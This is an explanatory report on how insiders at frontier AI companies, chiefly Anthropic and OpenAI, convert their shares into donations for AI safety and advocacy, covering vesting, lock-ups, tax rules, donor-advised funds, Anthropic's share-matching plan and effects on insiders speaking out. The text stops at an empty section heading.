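# How AI company insiders turn their shares into funding for AI safety and advocacy, and what that does to speaking out

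## Who the insiders are and where their wealth comes from

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Their insiders are the founders, employees and former employees who hold shares. Those shares have become very valuable. Anthropic's first outside investors paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share in 2021, according to the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), and the company sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. Some insiders have said they will give part of this wealth to charity, AI safety research (work meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) and political advocacy about AI.

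These people are valuable as critics as well as donors because they know the companies from the inside. A donation can pay for researchers, lobbyists or election advertising, but it doesn't reveal what an engineer saw at work. So it matters whether insiders who donate also speak publicly or donate instead.

### From grant to sale

Technology start-ups pay their staff partly in shares, usually through stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs), which saves cash and gives employees a reason to stay. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at the exercise price, which the company sets on the day of the grant. If the exercise price is $1 and the share now trades at $80, the option is worth $79. An RSU is a promise of a share at no charge.

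The employee earns both over time by staying in the job, a process called vesting. If she leaves, she keeps what has vested and normally forfeits the rest, although she usually has to exercise vested options within a set period.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, gives the terms of its top executives' stock awards. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options at $1.30 each when he joined in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A quarter of them vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. The restricted stock units (RSUs) of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, carried a condition besides length of service: the registration statement for the stock market listing had to take effect. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's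 Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic would have booked $2.9 billion of RSU expense had the offering closed on 30 June 2026, which suggests that this condition applied well beyond the two of them. Employees with such units had no shares from them to sell or give away before the listing, regardless of how long they had worked there.

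Hannah, an engineer invented to show how the steps fit together, joins Anthropic on 1 April 2024 with 48,000 options to buy shares at $1.30 each, on Rao's vesting schedule. (All share prices here are adjusted for the September 2026 share split.) For a year she has nothing to sell. On 1 April 2025 the first 12,000 options vest, and another 1,000 vest each month after that.

She still can't sell her shares on a public market, because Anthropic is private. Her best chance is a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders of a private company's shares may sell some of them at a set price. Anthropic ran one in 2025, buying back shares itself at a company valuation of $61.5 billion. Only people who had worked there for two years could take part, and each could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a cap of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires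 this month*. Hannah has worked there for one year, so she has to wait.

The next offer came in February 2026. This time outside investors were the buyers, and employees needed only twelve months' service to sell, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. Hannah has 24,000 vested options when the sale completes in April. She exercises 4,000 of them for $5,200, sells the shares at $25.91 each and clears about $98,000 before tax. This is her first chance to sell, two years after she joined.

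Sellers across the company received $4.66 billion for about 180 million shares, according to IBTimes UK's account of the filing. Anthropic had arranged $5 billion to $6 billion for the sale. The terms may have changed in the meantime, but the shortfall is consistent with some people choosing to keep their shares. Seven months later, the share price had more than tripled.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Hannah now has 27,000 vested options left, worth about $2.2 million at the listing price after she pays to exercise them. She cannot yet access most of that money because of the lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. Companies and their banks impose lock-ups to prevent a rush of insider selling from driving down the price. At Anthropic, eligible staff could transfer up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.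 If that applies to Hannah's vested options, she can sell 2,700 shares for about $220,000 after paying to exercise the options.

A further 35% unlocks in early 2027. IBTimes UK, citing the filing, ties this release to the annual results for 2026, while Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* ties it to the company's first quarterly results after the listing; these are probably the same announcement. The largest release comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May 2027 if those are late. Lock-ups also affect charities, because many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to an Associated Press report on KSL.

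Even then Hannah will not be able to sell whenever she likes. Most staff will have to use a trading plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint reports that Anthropic requires many of them to wait 60 days between setting up the plan and selling. The legal minimum is 30 days. Hannah's last options vest in April 2028.

The founders have a longer lock-up, which runs until the results for the third quarter of 2027 or for 365 days, whichever ends sooner, with an early release of up to 29% of their holdings in spring 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million, in the offering itself. No other existing holders sold shares in the offering.

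### How large the fortunes are

Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. According to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, valuing it at $1.5 trillion in the largest stock market debut on record. Nearly all of the $81 billion from the sale went to the company, so the insiders' gain is in the value of the shares they kept.

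The $1.5 trillion figure is fully diluted, meaning it counts shares that do not exist yet. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a repost of market commentary, about 13.2 billion shares exist after the offering, worth $1.1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion also includes 1.77 billion employee options, 1.07 billion unvested RSUs and 2.05 billion shares that Anthropic has set aside for future grants. No employee owns any of that reserve, which is worth about $170 billion at the listing price.

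The options and RSUs give a rough idea of what staff hold. At $83 a share, the options, which had an average exercise price of $2.91, were worth about $142 billion, and the unvested RSUs about $89 billion. These figures are before tax and exclude shares that employees already own outright. Much of this wealth still depends on people staying in their jobs. Only about half of the options, by value, had vested by 30 June 2026.

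Dividing these sums by the number of employees would be misleading, because most of the gain belongs to people who were at the company when options had low exercise prices. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, so at least four in five of the current staff arrived after 2024. The exercise price of options granted to executives rose from $2.38 in June 2025 to $17.66 in February 2026. The average for all outstanding options is only $2.91, so most of them date from the years when the price was low. Former employees also hold some of the gain. The filing does not break holdings down by employee, and IBTimes UK rightly warns against guessing how many people will end up with $100 million.

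The figures are clearer for the founders, who each hold roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price, according to a second Financial Express article, *Anthropic IPO*. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and Anthropic adds its own shares to employees' gifts. The company has also put its own shares, equal to 5% of its fully diluted total, into a Public Benefit Fund. No insider owns these shares, and Anthropic says they will not go to lobbying or political giving, as Olson reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026).

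All of these values move with the market. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026), Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed 17.1% above the offer price. Five days after the debut, they touched $80.01. A promise to give away a fixed number of shares therefore changes in value until someone sells them.

OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, is still private. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026). By the autumn it was negotiating a new round of about $30 billion that could raise the valuation above $1.4 trillion. Sam Altman, its chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given the work that safety required, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). Greg Brockman, its president, expects the company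 to be ready in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, its staff depend on tender offers, such as the one in 2025 when they sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Google DeepMind's staff don't depend on such offers, because its parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for two decades.

### Who may receive the money

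US law groups the recipients by which political activities they may engage in, and only donors to the most restricted group get tax relief.

| Recipient | Lobbying | Elections | Tax deduction for the donor | Donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | Yes | Usually private, except at private foundations |
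| Advocacy group, usually under section 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, in line with its purpose | Some, as long as this is not its main activity | No | Usually private |
| Super PAC, a political committee | Not its function | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them | No | Public |

A charity can study whether AI models deceive their users, publish the results and explain them to members of Congress without lobbying, in the narrow sense used here. It is lobbying when it urges members to vote for a particular bill, and many charities work under a formula that caps their spending on lobbying at $1 million a year. Advocacy groups have no such cap. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court struck down the limits on gifts to committees that spend independently of candidates.

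Political donations cost donors more than charitable ones because they aren't tax-deductible. If a donor's deduction saves 40 cents on the dollar, a $1 million gift to a charity costs $600,000. The same gift to a super PAC costs the full $1 million, and the donor's name appears in a public filing. An insider with no strong preference therefore has good reason to fund research and education rather than campaigns.

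### Effective altruism

Many early donors to AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010 and uses evidence and argument to try to work out where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. The philosopher Peter Singer is a major influence on it. Its adherents have favoured global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes, including those caused by AI. One of its early ideas was "earning to give", which holds that a person might do more good by taking a highly paid job and donating the salary than by working for a charity. Olson writes that Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to the movement. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, has recalled that he and Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. The movement's reputation suffered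 when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its main backers, went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud. Trump administration officials have also attacked it, largely for its interest in animals and its willingness to compare the value of different lives.

### Giving, speaking out, both or neither

An insider who worries about where AI is heading can give money, speak out, do both or do neither. Speaking out here means publicly criticising her own company or industry under her own name. Complaining to a manager does not count, though it may sometimes achieve more.

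If Hannah criticises Anthropic in the week of the listing and loses her job over it, she forfeits 17,000 unvested options worth about $1.4 million. If her criticism hurts the share price, her unsold stock also loses value. Anthropic's leaders seem aware that such sums can influence employees. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted answering that they would not be happy.

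Hannah faces the same pressure even if she plans to donate half of her stock to AI safety research. A fall in the price would shrink the donation along with her own savings, and she can tell herself that keeping quiet protects the research.

Giving might affect speaking out in several ways. One is substitution, in which an insider chooses to give money instead of speaking out, to achieve the same goal. Suppose Hannah drafts an open letter about weak safety testing, decides that giving $500,000 to an independent testing group would do more to fix the problem, and never sends the letter.

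Giving complements speaking out when it makes speaking out more likely or more effective. For example, the group might use Hannah's money to test her company's models and find serious faults. Hannah could then describe those findings to a newspaper under her own name, with evidence she would not otherwise have had.

Crowding out happens when giving leads donors to speak out less, even though they didn't choose to. Hannah makes the gift and intends to publish the letter as well. But the gift makes her feel that she has done her part, and she puts the letter off until nobody is interested in it.

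In both the first case and the last, an outsider sees a donor who says nothing in public. A third silent donor may never have meant to speak, in which case her gift took nothing away from the public debate. Telling these donors apart requires knowing what each would have done without the donation. Counting the people who both give and speak does not show whether giving affects speaking, because people who worry a great deal about AI are more likely to do both, even if neither act affects the other.

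## How shares become a donation, and how an employer can block it

An insider who wants to donate shares needs several other parties to cooperate, starting with her employer. A common route is a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity (the sponsor). The donor gives up ownership of the shares, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. Very rich donors often instead set up a private foundation, a charity they fund and control.

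| Step | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Vesting | The employer sets the schedule | The employee leaves too early |
| Consent to transfer | The employer, often its board | Refusal or delay; after a listing, the lock-up |
| Valuation | An appraiser for private shares, the market for listed ones | A faulty appraisal, which can cost the donor her deduction |
| Transfer to the fund | The donor and the sponsor | A missed deadline, or a sponsor that doesn't want the shares |
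| Sale | The sponsor | No buyer, or no consent from the company |
| Grant | The donor recommends, the sponsor approves | The donor never recommends one, or the recipient is not eligible |

### From vested shares to a grant

Hannah, the invented Anthropic engineer, decides to donate 1,000 shares. She can't give a charity her options, so she first pays $1,300 to exercise 1,000 of them.

Before a listing, Hannah might also need her employer's permission. Some private companies can in effect veto anything employees do with their shares, according to a 2025 CNBC report on NBC Los Angeles. They use this power to control who owns how much of the company, which is recorded in the cap table. After a listing, employees generally don't need consent, but the lock-up restricts them for a time. Hannah's 1,000 shares fit within the 10% that eligible Anthropic staff could transfer from the first day. If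 she wanted to give 10,000 shares, she would have to wait until 2027.

The size of her deduction depends on what the shares are worth. Listed shares have a market price, but for private shares worth more than $10,000, the donor has to hire an independent appraiser. Under the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025), a donor who deducts more than $5,000 for property such as private shares also has to file a form that the receiving charity signs.

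Mistakes at this stage can cost a donor the tax benefits of giving shares. In *Estate of Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023), a man had given shares in his family's company to a donor-advised fund two days before the company's sale closed. The US Tax Court denied him the deduction because his appraisal did not meet the rules. It also held him liable for tax on the gain because the sale was all but certain when he made the gift. An insider who donates shares when their sale in a tender offer is already practically settled could also owe tax on the gain.

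Once the sponsor accepts the shares, Hannah cannot take them back. The sponsor chooses when to sell. Sponsors usually sell listed shares quickly, which limits their exposure to price swings like those in Anthropic's first week of trading. Private shares may stay in the fund for years, because the sponsor has to find a buyer and may need the company's consent.

Hannah then recommends a grant, perhaps to a charity that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The sponsor checks that the recipient qualifies. It normally follows her advice but has no legal duty to. She can't use the account to support a candidate or a super PAC.

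### Giving shares directly or selling them first

Hannah could skip most of these steps by selling her shares and donating the cash. But she might then owe capital gains tax on the difference between what the shares cost and what they sell for. If they cost B, sell for V and are taxed at rate t, she has V − t(V − B) left to give. The sponsor, as a tax-exempt charity, pays no tax when it sells the shares, so a direct gift is worth the full V.

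Suppose a donor has shares worth $1 million that cost her nothing. If she lives in California and pays the top rates, she owes 37.1% on the gain. This consists of 20% in federal capital gains tax, 3.8% in federal net investment income tax and 13.3% in state income tax. After selling, she has:

$1,000,000 − 0.371 × ($1,000,000 − $0) = $629,000

If she lives in Texas, which has no state income tax, she pays only the federal 23.8% and has $762,000 left to give. These rates apply if she has owned the shares for more than a year and her other income already puts her in the top brackets.

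Giving the shares directly therefore gives charity 59% more than selling them first if the donor lives in California, and 31% more in Texas. Experts told CNBC that an organisation could receive up to 40% more, but that figure is too low for a Californian who pays the top tax rate and whose shares cost nothing.

The calculation ignores the income tax deduction, which a donor can claim either way. The Californian who sells first has only $629,000 to donate and deduct, while the direct donor gives $1 million.

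It also assumes that the shares cost nothing. This is nearly true for founders, who got their shares when the company was worth little, but many employees have a much higher cost for tax purposes. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* explains that restricted stock units generally count as pay when the company delivers the shares. The employee owes income tax on their value that day, and that value becomes B. If the shares were worth $600,000 on delivery and have since risen to $1 million, selling leaves the Californian with $851,600, so a direct gift adds $148,400 for charity instead of $371,000. Donating the shares on the day she receives them adds nothing over selling them first, because there is no gain to tax.

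Hannah is in a similar position if her options are non-qualified, because she would generally owe income tax when she exercises them. At a share price of $83, exercising 1,000 options gives her $81,700 of taxable pay, and she owes tax on that amount even if she donates every share the same day. A direct gift saves the most capital gains tax for founders and early employees whose shares cost little and have risen a lot in value.

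### Limits on the deduction

A donor can generally deduct the full market value of shares she has owned for more than a year. For gifts of such shares to public charities, including donor-advised funds, the deduction in any one year is limited to 30% of her adjusted gross income, which is roughly her total income before most deductions. She can carry any excess forward for up to five years, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025).

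The limit is lower for gifts of appreciated property, such as shares, to a private foundation, at 20% of income, according to CPA Practice Advisor. Cash gifts have higher limits, at 60% for public charities and 30% for private foundations. A donor who gives shares in an unlisted company to a private foundation can also generally deduct only what the shares cost her, which may be almost nothing. If she gives the same shares to a donor-advised fund, she can deduct their market value.

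Starting in 2026, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 lets donors deduct only the part of their yearly giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income. It also caps the value of the deduction for people in the top tax bracket at 35 cents per dollar, down from 37. Taft's *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA* notes that the changes leave the basic distinction between public charities and private foundations in place.

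Suppose a donor with an income of $2 million gives $1 million of listed shares to a donor-advised fund. The 30% limit allows her to deduct $600,000 this year, and the new floor reduces that by $10,000. She deducts $590,000, which saves her $206,500 in federal income tax, and carries the other $410,000 forward. If she gives the shares to her own foundation instead, she deducts $390,000 this year and saves $136,500.

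Most people in the United States would get no deduction for donating shares, because they take the standard deduction instead of itemising (listing individual expenses). Since 2026 they have been able to deduct up to $1,000 of gifts, or $2,000 for a couple, but only if the gifts are in cash, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*.

For the richest insiders, the income limit makes the deduction much less important than the saving on capital gains. If an Anthropic founder's only income for the year were about $280 million from selling shares in the listing, and he gave $1 billion of shares to a donor-advised fund, he could deduct about $83 million that year. Even with the same income in each of the next five years, he would use only about half of the $1 billion before the rest expired. The saving on capital gains has no such limit, so by giving the shares away instead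 of selling them, he would avoid up to $371 million in tax at the top California rate.

### How long the money can wait

The donor gets her deduction for the year she transfers the shares to a donor-advised fund, but a working charity receives nothing until the fund's sponsor makes a grant. US law sets no deadline for that grant and requires no annual payout from the fund, although some sponsors have their own rules for inactive accounts. Private foundations, by contrast, must pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year.

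As a group, donor-advised funds pay out much more than 5%. In the annual survey by the National Philanthropic Trust, itself a sponsor, their overall payout rate has long been above 20%. The survey calculates this rate by dividing a year's grants by the funds' total assets at the end of the previous year.

Critics object that this average can hide a large number of idle accounts. If 100 accounts hold $1 million each, the payout rate is 25% whether every account pays out a quarter of its money or 25 accounts pay out everything and the other 75 pay out nothing. The total can also include transfers from one donor-advised fund to another, which count as grants even though no working charity has received the money.

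Defenders of the funds point out that a donor may reasonably save for several years to make one large grant, so a year without grants doesn't show that she has lost interest. The tax rules also encourage donors to contribute well before they make grants. Because the 0.5% floor applies every year, Greenberg Traurig suggests that some donors put several years' worth of giving into a donor-advised fund at once and spread the grants over later years.

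The overall payout rate is a poor guide to what AI insiders will do, because many of their accounts are likely to be new and some hold shares that the sponsor can't sell yet. Sponsors report the grants they make but don't have to say which account each grant came from, so outsiders may know that an insider has transferred shares without learning whether the money has reached an AI safety group.

### OpenAI's donation rounds

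Many OpenAI employees could not make the transfer that a donation requires. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later built a commercial business under the nonprofit's control. Instead of ordinary shares, it gave employees profit participation units (PPUs), which entitled them to part of the business's future profits. An agreement that CNBC saw prohibited employees from transferring their equity without the board's explicit approval.

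OpenAI restated this position in July 2025, when it warned about firms offering unauthorised investments in its equity. OpenAI (2025) said that nobody could transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any attempted transfer without consent was void. An employee could not avoid the restriction by giving her units to a charity.

OpenAI let employees donate equity in 2021 and 2022. In 2023, it let at least one person donate as an exception. It held a tender offer early in 2024, and executives and finance staff told employees to expect a chance to donate soon afterwards. The company then postponed the donation round indefinitely.

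Employees could still sell. In late 2024, roughly 400 current and former employees had the chance to sell shares to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, at $210 each (Goldman, 2024). An employee could give the cash from such a sale to charity, but only after paying tax on any gain.

By the spring of 2025, staff were raising the problem repeatedly on Slack and at all-hands meetings. Before one of these meetings, they submitted many questions about donating equity. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told them that the company's first priority was its current funding round and its second was converting to a for-profit structure. OpenAI would turn to donations after that, according to a person familiar with her remarks.

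Three people described the dispute to CNBC but would not give their names because they feared retaliation, even though they were complaining about a benefit rather than warning about dangerous AI. One said OpenAI was "at least a year late" in offering the opportunity.

OpenAI employees had some reason to be cautious. The company could once claw back equity they had already earned and limit who took part in share sales. Some worried that they would lose their equity if they broke agreements not to disparage the company. After CNBC reported on these powers in 2024, OpenAI changed its policy and let both current and former employees sell in its tender offers.

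An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company needed to manage its cap table well and "know who's on it", and was not singling out charitable gifts. The company also said equity donations would become easier once it had restructured, and possibly gone public.

Many OpenAI employees care about AI safety, and CNBC suggested that the company might also have delayed donations to keep safety charities that oppose its commercial plans from becoming part-owners. CNBC offered no direct evidence of this motive. It is also unclear why donations would have made these charities part-owners, because OpenAI had already chosen a donor-advised fund sponsor, Dechomai. If all donated units went to Dechomai, it would be the only new owner, and safety groups would receive cash after it sold the units. Because donations would add only one owner, OpenAI's stated concern about knowing its owners doesn't fully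 explain the delay either.

In October 2025 OpenAI held a much larger tender offer. Each person could sell up to $30 million of shares, three times the previous cap, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. More than 600 current and former employees sold, and about 75 of them reached the cap. OpenAI completed its restructuring at the end of that month.

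The donation round opened in November. Field reports in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that OpenAI's equity team emailed current and former employees to say that those with eligible shares could donate them. By then the company had closed its funding round and finished restructuring, so the order of events matches what Friar had told staff. This makes her explanation more credible than the theory about safety charities, but it doesn't rule that theory out.

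The email gave people considerably less time to choose how much to donate and settle the details than the 20 business days that US securities rules require for a tender offer. Yet OpenAI strongly recommended that they consult a tax or financial adviser first. A source told Field that some people were struggling to take part. Others had fewer units left to give because of the short notice and a delay that the source put at about 18 months. The source also complained that OpenAI had used equity donations to attract new employees.

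Someone who sold units in October to donate the cash had less to give per unit than a colleague who kept theirs to donate directly. The tender offer paid about $430 per unit, which left about $270 for charity if the seller had acquired the unit for nothing and paid tax at 37.1%. The colleague could donate a unit in November, when its fair market value was about $483, according to Field's source.

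The delay increased the value of gifts from people who kept their units throughout. A thousand units would have sold for $210,000 in late 2024 and were worth about $483,000 a year later. But nobody could have counted on that rise, and the charities went without the money in the meantime.

Some of the October sellers put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by The Currency. The amount they transferred is not public, and it is not known how much of it has since reached AI safety groups or any other charity.

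No further donation round has become public since November 2025. Employees did get another chance to sell in August 2026, when OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares directly from current and former staff, according to Yicai's *OpenAI回购70亿美元员工股份* (2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

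While OpenAI remains private, it can decide when employees may donate equity and how long they have to respond. That could discourage potential donors, including former employees, from criticising the company in public, because they may need its permission to donate. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has ever refused a donation because the donor had criticised it, but an employee waiting for the next donation round can't be sure that it never would.

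## Anthropic's matching of employee share donations

When an employee donates shares to charity, Anthropic donates shares of its own to match. The number depends on when the employee received a job offer, under a donation matching plan that the company filed with its S-1, the registration document for the listing. Anthropic gives three shares for each one an early employee donates. It gives one for each share donated by anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, which quotes the plan.

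Anthropic also limits how much of an employee's equity it will match. Its job adverts once offered the 3-to-1 match on up to 50% of an equity grant, and its careers page later offered the 1-to-1 match on up to 25%. The cut-off in the plan is May 2024, though some accounts date the change to 2025, perhaps because outsiders first noticed the new wording around then. Employees who joined and pledged under the old terms appear to have kept them.

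Hannah, the invented engineer, started work on 1 April 2024, so her offer letter came before the cut-off. If she donates 1,000 shares, Anthropic adds 3,000. If a colleague who accepted the same job that June donates 1,000 shares, Anthropic adds only 1,000.

The matching shares are Class N common stock, which has no voting rights, so the charities and funds that receive them gain no say in how Anthropic is run.

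### What 1,000 shares send to charity

Suppose one employee has 1,000 shares under the old terms and another has 1,000 under the newer ones. All of their shares vest, and both pledge as much as Anthropic will match. The dollar values use the closing price on 27 November 2026, which was $91.88 according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

| | Old terms: 3-to-1, up to 50% | Newer terms: 1-to-1, up to 25% |
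|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee gives | 500 | 250 |
| Shares Anthropic adds | 1,500 | 250 |
| Shares charity receives | 2,000 | 500 |
| Shares the employee keeps | 500 | 750 |
| Value to charity | $183,760 | $45,940 |

The newer terms cut the largest possible matched gift by three-quarters. The lower ratio halves what charity receives for each matched share, from four shares to two, and the lower cap halves the number of shares Anthropic will match. Even if the second employee gave away all her shares, charity would receive 1,250, because Anthropic would match only the first 250.

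Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the cut in public, but the cost of the old terms is one likely reason. If every employee had pledged the maximum, the company would have given charity 1,500 shares for every 1,000 it granted as pay. Under the newer terms, it would give 250. Anthropic makes these donations in shares, so the cost falls on its other shareholders, who each end up owning a slightly smaller part of the company.

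### From pledge to match

Employees first pledge part of their equity and donate it later. According to Protos, the match applies when an employee donates vested shares. If an employee leaves before her pledged shares vest, she cannot donate those shares, so Anthropic does not match them.

The rules are less clear for an employee who leaves with vested shares she has pledged but not yet donated. Suppose an employee on the old terms has pledged 500 of her 1,000 shares and leaves when 500 have vested. If the plan lets her count all 500 towards her pledge, charity could still receive 2,000 shares. If the pledge covers half of each batch as it vests, she can give only 250 with a match, and charity receives 1,000. If leaving ends the match altogether, charity receives only what she gives herself. Press accounts of the plan do not report which rule applies, though it could matter a great deal to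 an employee who thinks she might lose her job for criticising Anthropic.

These accounts also leave unclear when, if ever, a pledge becomes binding on the employee. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, notes that the final amount will depend on whether employees follow through. Anthropic's financial accounts also treat donations differently from pledges. After employees donated shares in August 2026, the company recorded a $2 billion expense for the match in that quarter. If a pledge were enough to oblige the company to match it, the company would presumably have recorded the expense when employees pledged.

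### Where matched gifts can go

Employees choose their causes, according to UA.News. KSL reports that they can give through donor-advised funds and that Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that some employees have invited charity representatives to the company's San Francisco offices to help them plan their giving.

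Protos describes the match as applying to gifts "to charity". If it covers only those gifts, super PACs don't qualify, and advocacy groups probably don't either. The match would then add to the tax system's existing preference for charitable over political giving.

For example, an employee on the old terms has $100,000 of shares that cost her nothing, and she pays the top tax rates in California. If she gives the shares to a charity, it receives $400,000 including the match. If she sells them to support a super PAC, she has $62,900 left to give after capital gains tax. The charity therefore gets more than six times as much as the super PAC would, before counting her income tax deduction. On the newer terms, the charity gets $200,000, a little more than three times as much as the super PAC would.

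An employee might still prefer the super PAC, but only if she believes a dollar of election spending does more than six times as much good as a dollar of charitable spending, or three times as much if she joined after the cut-off.

### How much employees have pledged

Anthropic reported in its S-1 that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. From that number, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of shares and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion in matching shares, assuming a price of about $95 a share.

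The reserve alone doesn't reveal how much employees have pledged. If all of it were for 3-to-1 gifts, employees would have pledged about 183 million shares. If all of it were for 1-to-1 gifts, they would have pledged 550 million. The split between the two kinds of gift can be worked out from TechCrunch's own total. At $95 a share, $23 billion is about 242 million shares. If A is the number of shares pledged under the 3-to-1 terms and B the number pledged under the 1-to-1 terms, then:

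A + B = 242 million

3A + B = 550 million

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2A = 308 million, so A is 154 million and B is 88 million. Anthropic would need 462 million shares, or 84% of the reserve, to match the first group.

The estimate depends on that 84%, but a somewhat different figure wouldn't change it much. Employees would have pledged about 257 million shares if 80% of the reserve were for 3-to-1 gifts, and 220 million if 90% were.

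The share price makes a similar difference. The table shows the same 242 million pledged shares and 550 million matching shares at four prices.

| Share price | Employees' pledged shares | Anthropic's matching shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | $20.1 billion | $45.7 billion |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $21.2 billion | $48.2 billion |
| $91.88 (close on 27 November) | $22.2 billion | $50.5 billion |
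| $95.00 (TechCrunch's assumption) | $23.0 billion | $52.3 billion |

The last figure is slightly below TechCrunch's $53 billion because the reserve is somewhat more than 550 million shares.

A rough check against Anthropic's own statements suggests that TechCrunch's estimate is plausible and may be a little low. In October 2026 Anthropic said that about 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", counting the founders' pledges, the employee programme and its Public Benefit Fund, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The fund accounts for 5%. The founders' pledges, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the offer price, come to about 1.35 billion shares, or 8% of the company's fully diluted total of 16.9 billion. The employees' pledges and the match add 4.7%, which brings the total to nearly 18%.

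Anthropic would contribute about 70% of the shares in the employee programme, and employees the other 30%. Employees' own shares make up about $23 billion, or 15%, of TechCrunch's widely repeated total of $156 billion for charity. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that this total includes the Public Benefit Fund, which the company controls, and leaves out the founders' pledges.

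Still, $23 billion is a very large amount for a group of employees to promise. The 242 million shares are about as many as one of the founders holds. UA.News' description suggests that the matching shares go wherever the employees' shares go. If so, employees on the old terms would decide where four shares go for every one they give up.

### Who takes part

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the programme, according to Canelakes. That is roughly 2,650 people. The figure doesn't measure how much each person has pledged, because someone who pledges 1% of her shares counts the same as someone who pledges half.

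Most of the pledged shares seem to come from a much smaller group. By the calculation above, people on the 3-to-1 terms pledged 154 million of the 242 million shares, or 64%. But they must make up less than a fifth of current staff, because most of today's employees arrived after 2024. Former employees may also account for some of the pledges. $22 billion divided among 2,650 people averages more than $8 million each, but many recent recruits have probably pledged far less.

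Some insiders had promised to give away part of their income long before they had valuable shares. Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill started in 2009, asks its members to donate at least 10% of their income throughout their working lives. It began with 23 people and now has nearly 11,500 members in 120 countries, according to Infobae.

The pledge originally committed members to fighting poverty in developing countries. In 2014 the organisation reworded it to cover improving the lives of others, so members could also count donations for animal welfare or for reducing catastrophic risks from technology. Without that change, a member couldn't have fulfilled the pledge by funding AI safety research.

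Infobae reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis found at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the members. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to join, in 2010, while he was a student. Two other founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have signed. Other signatories include Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, and Jacob Coxon, who has since left Anthropic and warned publicly that people could lose control of superintelligent AI.

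In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* guessed that dozens of employees had signed, "if not hundreds". The Journal's count confirms dozens. The true number may be higher, since such a count misses anyone whose employer the analysts couldn't identify.

Even 200 signers would be less than a tenth of the people in the matching programme. Most participants have therefore made no public commitment associated with effective altruism, and the movement's priorities may not predict where they will give. A minority could still direct much of the money, because many of Anthropic's first employees were close to the movement, and early employees have the most valuable shares and the better match. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that effective altruist organisations and AI safety research would probably benefit.

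### When employees can transfer their shares

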